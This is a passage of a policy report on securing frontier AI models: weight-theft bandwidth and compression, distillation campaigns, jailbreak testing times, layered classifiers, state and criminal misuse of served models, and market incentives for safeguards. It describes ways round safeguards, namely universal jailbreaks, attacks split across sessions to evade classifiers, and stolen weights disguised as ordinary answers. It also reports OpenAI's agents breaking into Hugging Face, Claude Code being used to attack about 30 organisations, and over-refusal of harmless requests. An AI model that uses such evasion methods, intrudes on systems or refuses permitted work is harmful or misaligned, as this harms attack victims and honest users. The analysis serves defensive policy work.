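| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 40 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3 years | 5.5 months | 2 weeks |

The compression figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers who compress a model need the result to run well immediately, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. The team compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much data as its makers had used. The retrained model lost only 1.6% on a standard test of knowledge.

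The 0.1-bit figure is much less certain. Brown and colleagues inferred it from how closely a compressed 70-billion-weight model matched the original numbers, and did not show that a frontier model would still work when compressed that far. They also compressed a seven-billion-weight model to 1.52 bits and retrained it on far less data, and it scored only 48.5% on the same test. A security team should still plan for the smaller file, because a thief can keep improving the compression method after the theft.

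Each extra day a theft takes gives the developer another chance to notice it. If the chance of detection is 1% a day, a thief who needs three years has less than a one in 100,000 chance of finishing undetected. That chance is about 19% for a thief who needs five and a half months and 86% for one who needs two weeks.

A tight limit on outbound data is practical for a storage server or a research enclave, but much harder for servers that run a popular model. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a service with 100 million users sends out three terabytes a day, three times the size of the weights. The provider can cap each server separately so that an attacker who controls one gets very little, but an attacker with 1,000 servers could take a different part of the weights from each.

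The thief would also have to disguise the stolen data as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that a model's output is largely predictable, which helps a defender spot answers the model would not have produced. Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful and cheap. Others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use, though both views could be right for different systems.

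A cap on network transfers does not stop an engineer from carrying the weights out of the building. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and both studies of network theft exclude physical theft. The draft SL5 standard allows large transfers between enclaves only on encrypted physical media, which removes a network route but means that someone has to guard the drive. How well the cap protects the weights therefore depends on searches, escorts and two-person rules.

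### Where developers stand, and what more would cost

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, September 2024) said that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* now puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* gives lower estimates, accepting Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached SL2 and guessing that OpenAI was slightly above that. These estimates come from people who have not inspected the systems, so they support only a rough conclusion that developers are around SL2 or SL3.

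Anthropic, which has published more detail than most developers, reported in 2025 that it had introduced two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data to protect its weights, but it designed these measures against non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can do the work of whole teams of top researchers. The company does not promise to reach that level if other developers do not, because it fears falling behind rivals that spend less on security.

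In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic considers it plausible that its models will reach that ability as soon as early 2027. In May, the company doubted in the same document that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, Anthropic (2026) had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and was running real work in them to measure the lost productivity. It planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, but had put off the matching physical security. If both forecasts hold, models with that ability will arrive before the protection Anthropic recommends for them.

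Nobody has published a reliable price for SL4. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that full-scale data centres secured to SL5 would need tens of billions of dollars. That figure is for building the facilities, and developers already spend heavily on ordinary data centres, so the extra cost of security could be much lower. The Institute proposes starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them. This seems sensible, since a pilot would show what the security costs before anyone commits to the full amount.

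Lost research time may matter more to developers than money. A researcher who now tests four changes a day, one after another, could test only two if each needed an extra two hours for approval. Large training runs might be affected most. Some developers spread them over several sites that exchange huge amounts of data, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limits they propose could make this infeasible. The delay would be easier for developers to accept if every frontier developer faced it.

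### What thieves have taken so far

The public record contains leaks of weights but no confirmed theft by a state. RAND cites two leaks and considers at least one of them the loss of a frontier model. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company had shared the weights with researchers. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks provide little evidence of how well it guarded its own servers.

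Outsiders have also gained unauthorised access to a model without taking its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of finding out and closed the route the same day. But it found out from an outside tip, so a slow theft of the weights might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

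Trade secrets have proved easier to take. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites the Google case and a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. Limits on outgoing data can't stop such thefts, because ten pages of notes come to about 30 kilobytes, which would take three seconds to send even at the slowest speed in the table.

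RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to such knowledge and finds it harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories. Someone can pass on a valuable insight in a short conversation. A state that learned how a model was made would still need the chips and data to train its own, so protecting the weights remains worthwhile. But a law that protected only the weights would leave this knowledge as an easier target for a rival state.

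The lack of a confirmed state theft is weak evidence of good security. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security experts said the public never hears of the great majority of top state operations.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also get around these protections through distillation, in which it uses the model as a customer and trains its own model on the answers. Encryption, vetting and isolated storage don't prevent this because the rival never accesses the weights.

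In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) cited accusations that three American developers made in early 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

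Those figures help explain why distillation is hard to stop. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. The answers left as ordinary customer traffic, and if they averaged 1,000 words, they totalled about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights in the earlier example.

The White House supported the developers on 23 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum, NSTM-4, saying the government had information about such campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China.

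Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the accusers hold the account records. An accused company could reply that it was comparing products, or that it had bought access from a reseller in good faith. Sixteen million exchanges would be a lot for a product comparison, but nobody can tell from the records how much the answers improved any particular Chinese model. Brown and colleagues observe that models trained only on another model's answers usually perform significantly worse than that model. The copier also needs chips and a decent model of its own to start from. Distillation can therefore narrow a gap cheaply, but it is a poor substitute for stealing the weights.

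Developers can partly defend against copying by verifying customers' identities, limiting each account's queries, looking for accounts that behave alike, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. Each of these measures also inconveniences honest customers. Per-account limits don't stop someone with thousands of accounts, and a copier banned by one developer can move to another.

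Sharing warnings would help with that last problem, but competitors worry that antitrust law forbids them to coordinate. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced on 23 July, would give them a legal defence if they cooperated in good faith against specified AI security risks. Companies already have such protection when they share information about ordinary cyber threats, as Sen. Adam Schiff's office notes in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The change is useful and would impose little burden, provided that companies do not use it to discuss prices or release dates.

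Two other bills target those who copy models. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April, would require the government to assess these attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. In August, Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, whose official title describes almost the same purpose. If Congress does not pass the bills by early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

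Sanctions might deter a company that needs American chips or customers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) therefore recommends that the government link its response to distillation with its controls on advanced chips. Sanctions would do less against a company that has already lost access to both chips and customers. They could also penalize academics and start-ups that use distillation for ordinary work. Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026) supports the House bill but recommends amending it so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

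### What a law can require now

A law could reasonably require every frontier developer to reach about SL3 now. The necessary security measures exist, and the leading companies may already be close. The law could specify the result, that no employee acting alone and no outsider less capable than a state can remove the weights, and have independent testers check this by trying to remove them. Developers would keep a register of every copy of the weights and report any unauthorised access, whether or not anyone was hurt. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the company's proposal for legislation, already counts the removal of weights as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured.

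For the most capable models, the law could set a date for reaching SL4 and require visible progress before then. Hardware limits on storage servers could come early, and encryption during use could follow as suitable chips become available. Developers could also put hidden watermarks in their weights. Brown and colleagues found that these take few resources and are fairly robust. They would help prove where a stolen copy came from, but only if the copy was found.

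Requiring SL5 today would effectively ban frontier models, since nobody knows how to achieve it. But a law could stop developers from making it impossible later. A data centre designed without shielding or separate secure areas may be very expensive to convert, so the law should require these features before construction. The government would probably have to help with vetting and threat warnings, whichever agency was in charge.

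Developers should have a more modest duty to guard against distillation, because a company that sells a model's answers cannot stop customers from training other models on them. A law could require developers to check the identity of their heaviest users and report large coordinated campaigns, without holding them responsible for every copied answer.

Even with these duties in place, there would be a period in which a determined state could probably steal the strongest models. Security good enough to prevent this will not be ready in time, so if legislators consider a particular ability too dangerous to let a state steal, they would have to stop developers from training a model with that ability until such security exists.

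## Whether safeguards on served models stop determined misuse

Misusing a served model is easier than stealing one, because anyone who opens an account can ask it for help and only the provider's safeguards limit what they get. Rescorla rated those safeguards modestly effective. For hacking, the evidence from 2026 supports that rating. Experts defeated some of the best-defended systems within hours, and states and criminals have used served models in real attacks. Safeguards against biological weapons are often much stronger, though experts have broken those too.

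### How the layers work

Developers start by training the model to refuse misuse. They reward it for declining prohibited requests and answering harmless ones, and they attack it with hostile prompts so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model it released in September, gives the results for refusal alone. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hostile hacking prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 98.2% of the most serious biology requests, and Sol refused 10.3%.

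OpenAI had other AI models write these prompts to defeat its earlier models, so those models' scores are far worse than they would be in ordinary use. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is fair evidence that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks. Still, 8.5% of the hacking prompts worked. If each prompt independently had that chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once.

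Classifiers are separate programs that check the conversation as it happens. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology or hacking. If it does, a slower model identifies what kind of prohibited help, if any, the answer might contain, and blocks the most dangerous kinds. Some classifiers use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. If one of these classifiers predicts a harmful answer, the system pauses the text while another check decides whether to continue. An attacker has to get the same request past several systems, which OpenAI trains separately so that they are less likely to share a weakness.

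A classifier that checks only one conversation can miss a crime spread over many. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts into an attack. It therefore also monitors accounts. When an account passes a risk threshold, automated systems, and sometimes a person, examine it more closely. The company can then make the model refuse more of that customer's requests, or suspend the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each of their users so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product, but the labels are optional.

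Suspending a customer achieves little if they can return under another name, so providers also check identities, at least for their most sensitive services. These checks stop casual offenders better than organised ones, such as the groups that Anthropic reported had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy its models.

A suspended customer can also move to a competitor. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats and vulnerabilities under a voluntary agreement. All six support the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body he runs. Their warnings do not reach xAI or the Chinese developers, which are not members.

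### How long experts need

Britain's AISI tests safeguards by attacking them. It looks mainly for universal jailbreaks, each of which works on a wide range of prohibited requests. These matter most in hacking, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. A universal jailbreak spares the attacker from having to find a new one at every step, which OpenAI argues would steeply increase the effort required.

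AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before the model's launch. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, and they did not appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

The previous model, GPT-5.5, had lasted about six hours before testers jailbroke it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify the final version.

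The earlier results in the table come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which does not name the models.

| Model | Field | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Hacking | Often within hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| Later of two leading models released six months apart (2024–2025) | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
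| Earlier of the two | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours shows that work on safeguards makes them harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had still broken every system it had tested by then, and protection was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the leader of AISI's attack team, reported that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were not reliably safer. In one comparison, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work developers do on their defences, so a legal duty could plausibly improve the weakest defences.

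These times are hard to translate into real risk. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the testers read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, which outside criminals can't see. A novice would also need far longer than an expert. But once one person discovers a jailbreak, others can copy it. The ten-minute result relied on a jailbreak that was already public, so a novice might have done nearly as well. States can also pay experts to work on the problem for months.

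### What classifiers block and what they cost

The most detailed study of classifiers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) offered testers bounties for getting a model to answer eight prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in detail. They counted a vulnerability as serious if one method got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

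The older design checked questions and answers separately, and testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts. A newer design judged each answer together with the question, and testers found two in 226,000 attempts. At the old rate, they would have found about four in that many attempts, so chance could explain the difference. The time testers needed is slightly better evidence that the newer design is stronger. Four people found methods that defeated the older design on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Testers found only one such method against the newer design, and it took 100 hours.

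The newer design used 50% more compute, so the team added a lightweight first check that reads the model's activations and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. This cut the compute used by a factor of 40. An earlier generation had added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If that figure carries over, the new system adds roughly 1%, and a developer could hardly object to a legal duty because of the compute required.

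The final system would also have refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier generation. On a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day, that would mean 50,000 refusals instead of 380,000. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester got all eight answers in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

This is a strong result, but Anthropic designed the test and judged the answers. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The study also concerns weapons that few honest customers ask about in detail, so its low refusal rate is weak evidence of how often similar safeguards would refuse honest questions about hacking.

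OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 monitor caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content but only 80.6% of high-risk hacking content on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The company also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, which fell to zero after repairs. AISI still found other jailbreaks, so blocking a known one shows little about how well the system will resist the next.

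The results for Astra were better. Four private testing companies looked for jailbreaks that would unlock prohibited help without making the model less capable, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing attack code, and it says it has taken measures against them. The better results may reflect real progress since GPT-5.6, but the testers and criteria also changed.

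Stronger safeguards can also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, an outside group that tested biology requests, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

### What states and criminals have done

The clearest example of state misuse is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases.

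People chose the targets and built the software that directed the agents. Claude then explored the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. At the peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several a second. Claude's mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, slowed the attackers down.

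Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and alerted victims and the authorities. Refusal training had not stopped the operation, because the model treated the tasks as legitimate security work. Account monitoring did detect it, but too late for some of the victims. Outsiders cannot verify most of this, including the estimate of the model's share of the work, because Anthropic did not publish technical traces for other defenders to check.

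Criminals with fewer resources have also found served models useful. In February 2026, Amazon's security team described a Russian-speaking attacker, possibly a small group, who used several commercial AI services while breaking into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on when a network was well defended. Because the attacker used more than one AI service, no single provider could see all of the activity. The young man in Addis Ababa whom Uren described is a similar case.

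In June, Meserole told Congress that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents at every stage of an attack, from scouting a network to removing its data. He also described malware that used an AI model to write malicious functions as needed during an attack, and relatively unskilled criminals who sold AI-written ransomware. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported in November fits this pattern, though some of those attackers used open models.

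Threat reports show that misuse happens, but they cannot show how much of it safeguards prevent. A developer can describe only the operations it noticed, and it chooses which of those to publish. The most skilful attackers are probably the least likely to be noticed. Ten reported cases might be nearly all of the misuse on a service or 1% of it, and a rise from one year to the next could mean more attacks or better monitoring. The reports also rarely show what the attackers would have achieved without the model.

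### Why an attack looks like a defence

A security engineer who finds a flaw in a program often writes a small attack, called a proof of concept, to confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. A criminal takes the same steps and then uses the attack on someone else's computer. Often the only difference is who owns the computer, and a classifier cannot detect that from the code.

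Biological misuse is easier to guard against. The UK AI Security Institute observes that developers can guard against a category of misuse more easily when the capabilities involved have few harmless applications.

Suppose one in 1,000 hacking-related requests comes from a criminal, and a filter blocks 80% of criminals' requests and 1% of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 80 from criminals and 999 from honest users, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are legitimate. A stricter filter would catch more criminals but block even more honest users. For hacking-related requests, account history and verified identity are therefore more useful than a better reading of each request, because they give some evidence of the user's purpose.

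Many security professionals think developers and the government have already gone too far. Two days after the Fable 5 shutdown, Stamos, Aboukhadijeh and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asked the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director to lift the export controls on Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 people had signed the letter by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

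The signatories mainly objected to the government's order, but they also said that Fable 5's own protections were so aggressive that security professionals had joked about them on launch day. Their most important technical argument was that judging whether code is insecure "is a necessary capability" in any model that writes secure code. If a developer removed it to stop attackers, its customers would end up with less secure programs. The signatories also asked that any regulation give developers time to repair faults and restrict models no more than public safety requires.

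Many of the signatories have relevant expertise, but they also use these models in their work and so have an interest in easy access. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, accepted that abilities differ between models, and said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the restricted Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. The argument about insecure code is convincing for everyday programming, but it does not show that everyone should have a model that can attack a network from start to finish.

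### Trusted access and those it leaves out

Developers have responded with trusted access programmes. Anthropic gave vetted organisations access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, which was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak.

Astra completes far more hacking requests for members than for users with standard access. It completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof of concept with standard access, and 92% with the form of access called Daybreak Blue. For authorised attacks that test a network's defences, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Members still face limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of hacking requests that went beyond the programme's intended scope.

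A member's account is therefore very valuable to a criminal, who may not need a jailbreak after stealing it. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security and continues to monitor their activity. A law that relied on trusted access would have to require both the extra security and the monitoring, because a vetted customer's account can still be stolen.

Small organisations have the most to lose. Meserole expects AI to make water companies, hospitals and local governments more attractive targets, because attackers can automate work that was once not worth their time. These organisations may have no security specialist to apply for access or act on what the model finds. OpenAI lets individuals apply but is admitting them in phases. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards will at first interfere with legitimate defensive work more than the company wants.

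Small organisations can still benefit if the companies that make their software have access to powerful models and fix the software for every customer, in line with CISA's secure-by-design principle. This works less well for old industrial equipment that has to be repaired separately, or for free software that volunteers maintain. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends giving such groups money, technical help and openly available defensive tools. That would probably help a small water company more than the right to apply for access to a powerful model, since the company has nobody to operate one.

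Foreign users can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. OpenAI is restricting access in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions, where honest users such as hospitals need to find flaws as much as those elsewhere do. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes mixed reactions among allied governments after Washington showed that it could cut off a frontier model immediately.

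### Fixed resistance or prompt repair

A law could set a fixed standard, for example that no expert can find a universal jailbreak. On the published evidence, that would keep most or all frontier models off the market. The law could instead require a model to resist jailbreaking for a set time, such as 100 hours, but the result would depend heavily on who ran the test, what they could see and which topic they chose. A developer might also tailor its defences to the test.

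The alternative is to require developers to detect misuse and repair safeguards quickly. Suppose an attacker needs one working day to find a universal jailbreak and can use it until the developer blocks it, then has to search again. If blocking it takes 14 days from the first use, the attacker has a working jailbreak 93% of the time. If blocking it takes one day, the figure falls to 50%. If stronger safeguards also increase the search time to 12 working days, or about 100 hours, it falls to 8%.

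For hacking, the evidence supports making detection and repair the main duty, with a modest minimum standard of resistance. Developers can reasonably ensure that a model withstands jailbreaks that are already public, and regulators can check this cheaply. The law could also require outside experts to attack each frontier model before release, with the kind of inside access that AISI had, and publish how long they needed to break its safeguards. Buyers and officials could then compare developers without a required score.

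After release, the developer would monitor accounts, accept reports of jailbreaks from anyone, and fix them by a deadline based on their severity. It would then search its records for earlier use of the same jailbreak and warn other developers. These demands are realistic, since OpenAI already runs a round-the-clock team to deal with new jailbreaks, and Anthropic's draft severity scale could help set the deadlines. Privacy commitments limit the search. For example, OpenAI has promised some customers that it will not retain their data.

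A developer can repair a jailbreak only after someone notices it, so the law should also require tests of detection. A regulator could have its experts use a new jailbreak from ordinary accounts, against practice targets, and measure how long the developer takes to respond. A developer that noticed nothing for a month would fail, even if it quickly repaired the jailbreaks that people reported.

Biological weapons justify a much higher standard before release. OpenAI expects an attacker to need help at many steps, which gives monitoring a chance to work, but a later fix cannot take back instructions someone has already received. Strict filters also do less harm to the public here, because fewer honest users need the answers. The law should therefore allow a developer to release a model capable of helping with biological weapons only if outside experts have made a serious and sustained attempt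 to find a jailbreak that reliably gets that help, and have failed.

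## Whether developers would secure their models without being made to

Developers built classifiers, trusted access programmes and account monitoring before any regulator could fine them for not doing so, and US federal law still requires none of these measures. Some people conclude that legal requirements would add a lot of cost and little security. Others reply that companies invest in security when it is profitable, and that much of what a frontier developer could do would protect people who are not its paying customers.

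### Reasons to protect a model anyway

The weights are probably a developer's most valuable property. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model loses much of its advantage if a rival gets a copy, so it has good reason to guard the weights even if no law requires it. Business customers give it another reason. A bank, for example, will usually ask for evidence of a provider's security before sending confidential records to its model, and it can choose another provider.

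Security incidents are also expensive for developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company faced subpoenas, two lawsuits and a federal inquiry. It began rebuilding its research systems within days, far sooner than a new law could have forced it to.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds competition for staff as an incentive. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tells recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, and he calls this the "Race to the Top". Few people can build frontier models, so rivals have reason to listen to them. Amodei is not a neutral judge of his own strategy, but he also describes the commercial race to the bottom as "very real" and asks for legislation.

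Anthropic has done some costly things that no law required. It gave outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

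Opponents of mandatory rules also argue that they can make matters worse. Compliance costs would be hardest on newcomers, so a badly designed rule could shield the biggest companies from competition without making their models any safer.

### What the company's own interest leaves out

In an earlier example, controls that cost $50 million were worth only $10 million to the developer, because outsiders would bear most of the damage. The size of that gap varies from one control to another.

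A developer's interest in security is closest to the public's when the threat is a competitor stealing the weights or copying the model through distillation, because the developer would lose the sales. The gap is wider when the thief is a foreign military, which may never sell a competing product. The developer might then lose little revenue from a theft that gave an adversary a serious new weapon. The case for leaving security to the market is therefore weakest at SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop states. In a submission to the US government, the Institute for Progress (2025) called this a "clear market failure" and argued that companies racing each other would risk falling behind if they spent enough to stop China's best state-backed hackers.

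Blocking misuse by paying customers protects the developer least. A criminal pays the same subscription as anyone else, and the filters that stop criminals also annoy honest users. The victim is usually a stranger to the developer, so the developer benefits mainly by avoiding blame, which it will get only if somebody traces the attack to its model. Isolating experimental agents falls in between, because an agent that escapes can damage the developer's systems as well as other people's.

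Customers cannot make up for all this, partly because they can't see most of the security they pay for. Suppose a careful provider spends $12 a month on each user and a careless one spends $10. A hospital might pay $5 more for the careful service, but if it can't tell them apart, both providers can charge the same price and the careless one earns $2 more per user. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. Outside audits and certificates reduce it, but the ones business customers commonly ask for concern the customer's own data. The hospital learns little from them about whether someone else can use the model to attack a different hospital, and it has no commercial reason to ask.

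### A release game

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of competition. Two developers, A and B, are about to release similar models, and each must decide whether to add a safeguard before release. If they release at the same time, each earns $100 million. The safeguard costs $20 million and delays the release, so a company that adds it alone also loses $40 million of business to its rival. A company that skips it expects to lose $30 million from incidents, through lawsuits and departing customers. The table shows what each company earns, in millions of dollars.

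| | B adds the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A adds the safeguard | A 80, B 80 | A 40, B 110 |
| A skips it | A 110, B 40 | A 70, B 70 |

If B adds the safeguard, A earns $110 million by skipping it and $80 million by adding it. If B skips it, A earns $70 million by skipping it and $40 million by adding it. A earns $30 million more by skipping it whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it and earn $70 million each, although each would have earned $80 million if both had added it.

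Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the developers' real situation in July. Many of their leaders and staff agreed that a slowdown might be necessary, but no company felt able to slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international way to limit the pace of AI development.

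A rule requiring both companies to add the safeguard changes the outcome if the expected penalty for skipping it is more than $30 million. Each company then does better by adding the safeguard, and each earns $80 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small in this example unless a court counted dozens of violations. The rule has to cover both companies, because if it covered only A, A would earn $40 million instead of $70 million.

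The result depends heavily on how much a company expects to lose if it skips the safeguard, which here is $30 million. If that loss were above $60 million, each company would add the safeguard without a rule. If it were between $20 million and $60 million, both would skip the safeguard but would benefit from a rule binding both. If it were below $20 million, both would skip the safeguard and oppose the rule, however much harm outsiders suffered.

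Protection against theft by a competitor probably belongs in the first group, at least for basic measures. Much misuse by customers probably belongs in the last, because little of the harm falls on the developer. A law therefore adds least when it requires companies to protect their weights from ordinary thieves, and most when it addresses threats from states and paying customers. Lawmakers should expect more resistance from the industry to rules of the second kind.

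Amodei's Race to the Top could change these numbers. If customers and recruits preferred the company with the safeguard, its rival would gain less by releasing first. If that gain were $5 million instead of $40 million, a company whose rival skipped the safeguard would earn $75 million by adding it and $70 million by skipping it, and both companies would add it. But this works only for safeguards that customers and recruits can see.

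### What the companies have promised

SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if its text is exemplary, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them.

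Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could promise much more just by adopting what others have already promised. The table gives security scores for the companies whose results the study discusses individually. These scores cover measures against theft of the weights and escape by the model itself.

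| Company | Overall | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |

Amazon gave nearly three pages of details, such as the encryption standards it uses, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon and Microsoft are two of the largest sellers of cloud computing, and their business customers ask about such details, so the two companies' scores fit the argument that customers demand security.

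The scores only weakly support the market-failure argument. No company scored above 40% on safeguards against misuse, while Amazon scored 74% on security, as one would expect if companies did more to protect their property than to protect strangers. But Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40% on both measures. The study suggests the difference could also arise because security teams can borrow established methods, while misuse teams have few to borrow.

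The scores also measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company that makes detailed promises and ignores them scores better than one with good security and a short framework. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious, a score of 18% does not mean a company has 18% of the security it needs.

The companies missing from the study may be better evidence than those in it. Six had promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so, including Mistral AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), which makes the GLM models. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never promised one. A voluntary scheme can't do anything about developers that stay out, and these include some of the leading makers of open-weight models.

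### How the promises have changed

SaferAI could also compare versions of xAI's framework. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations. By August it had dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" notify the authorities. A draft of the framework had included specific limits on dangerous abilities, but the final version left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before the final version, exceeded the draft limits on hacking.

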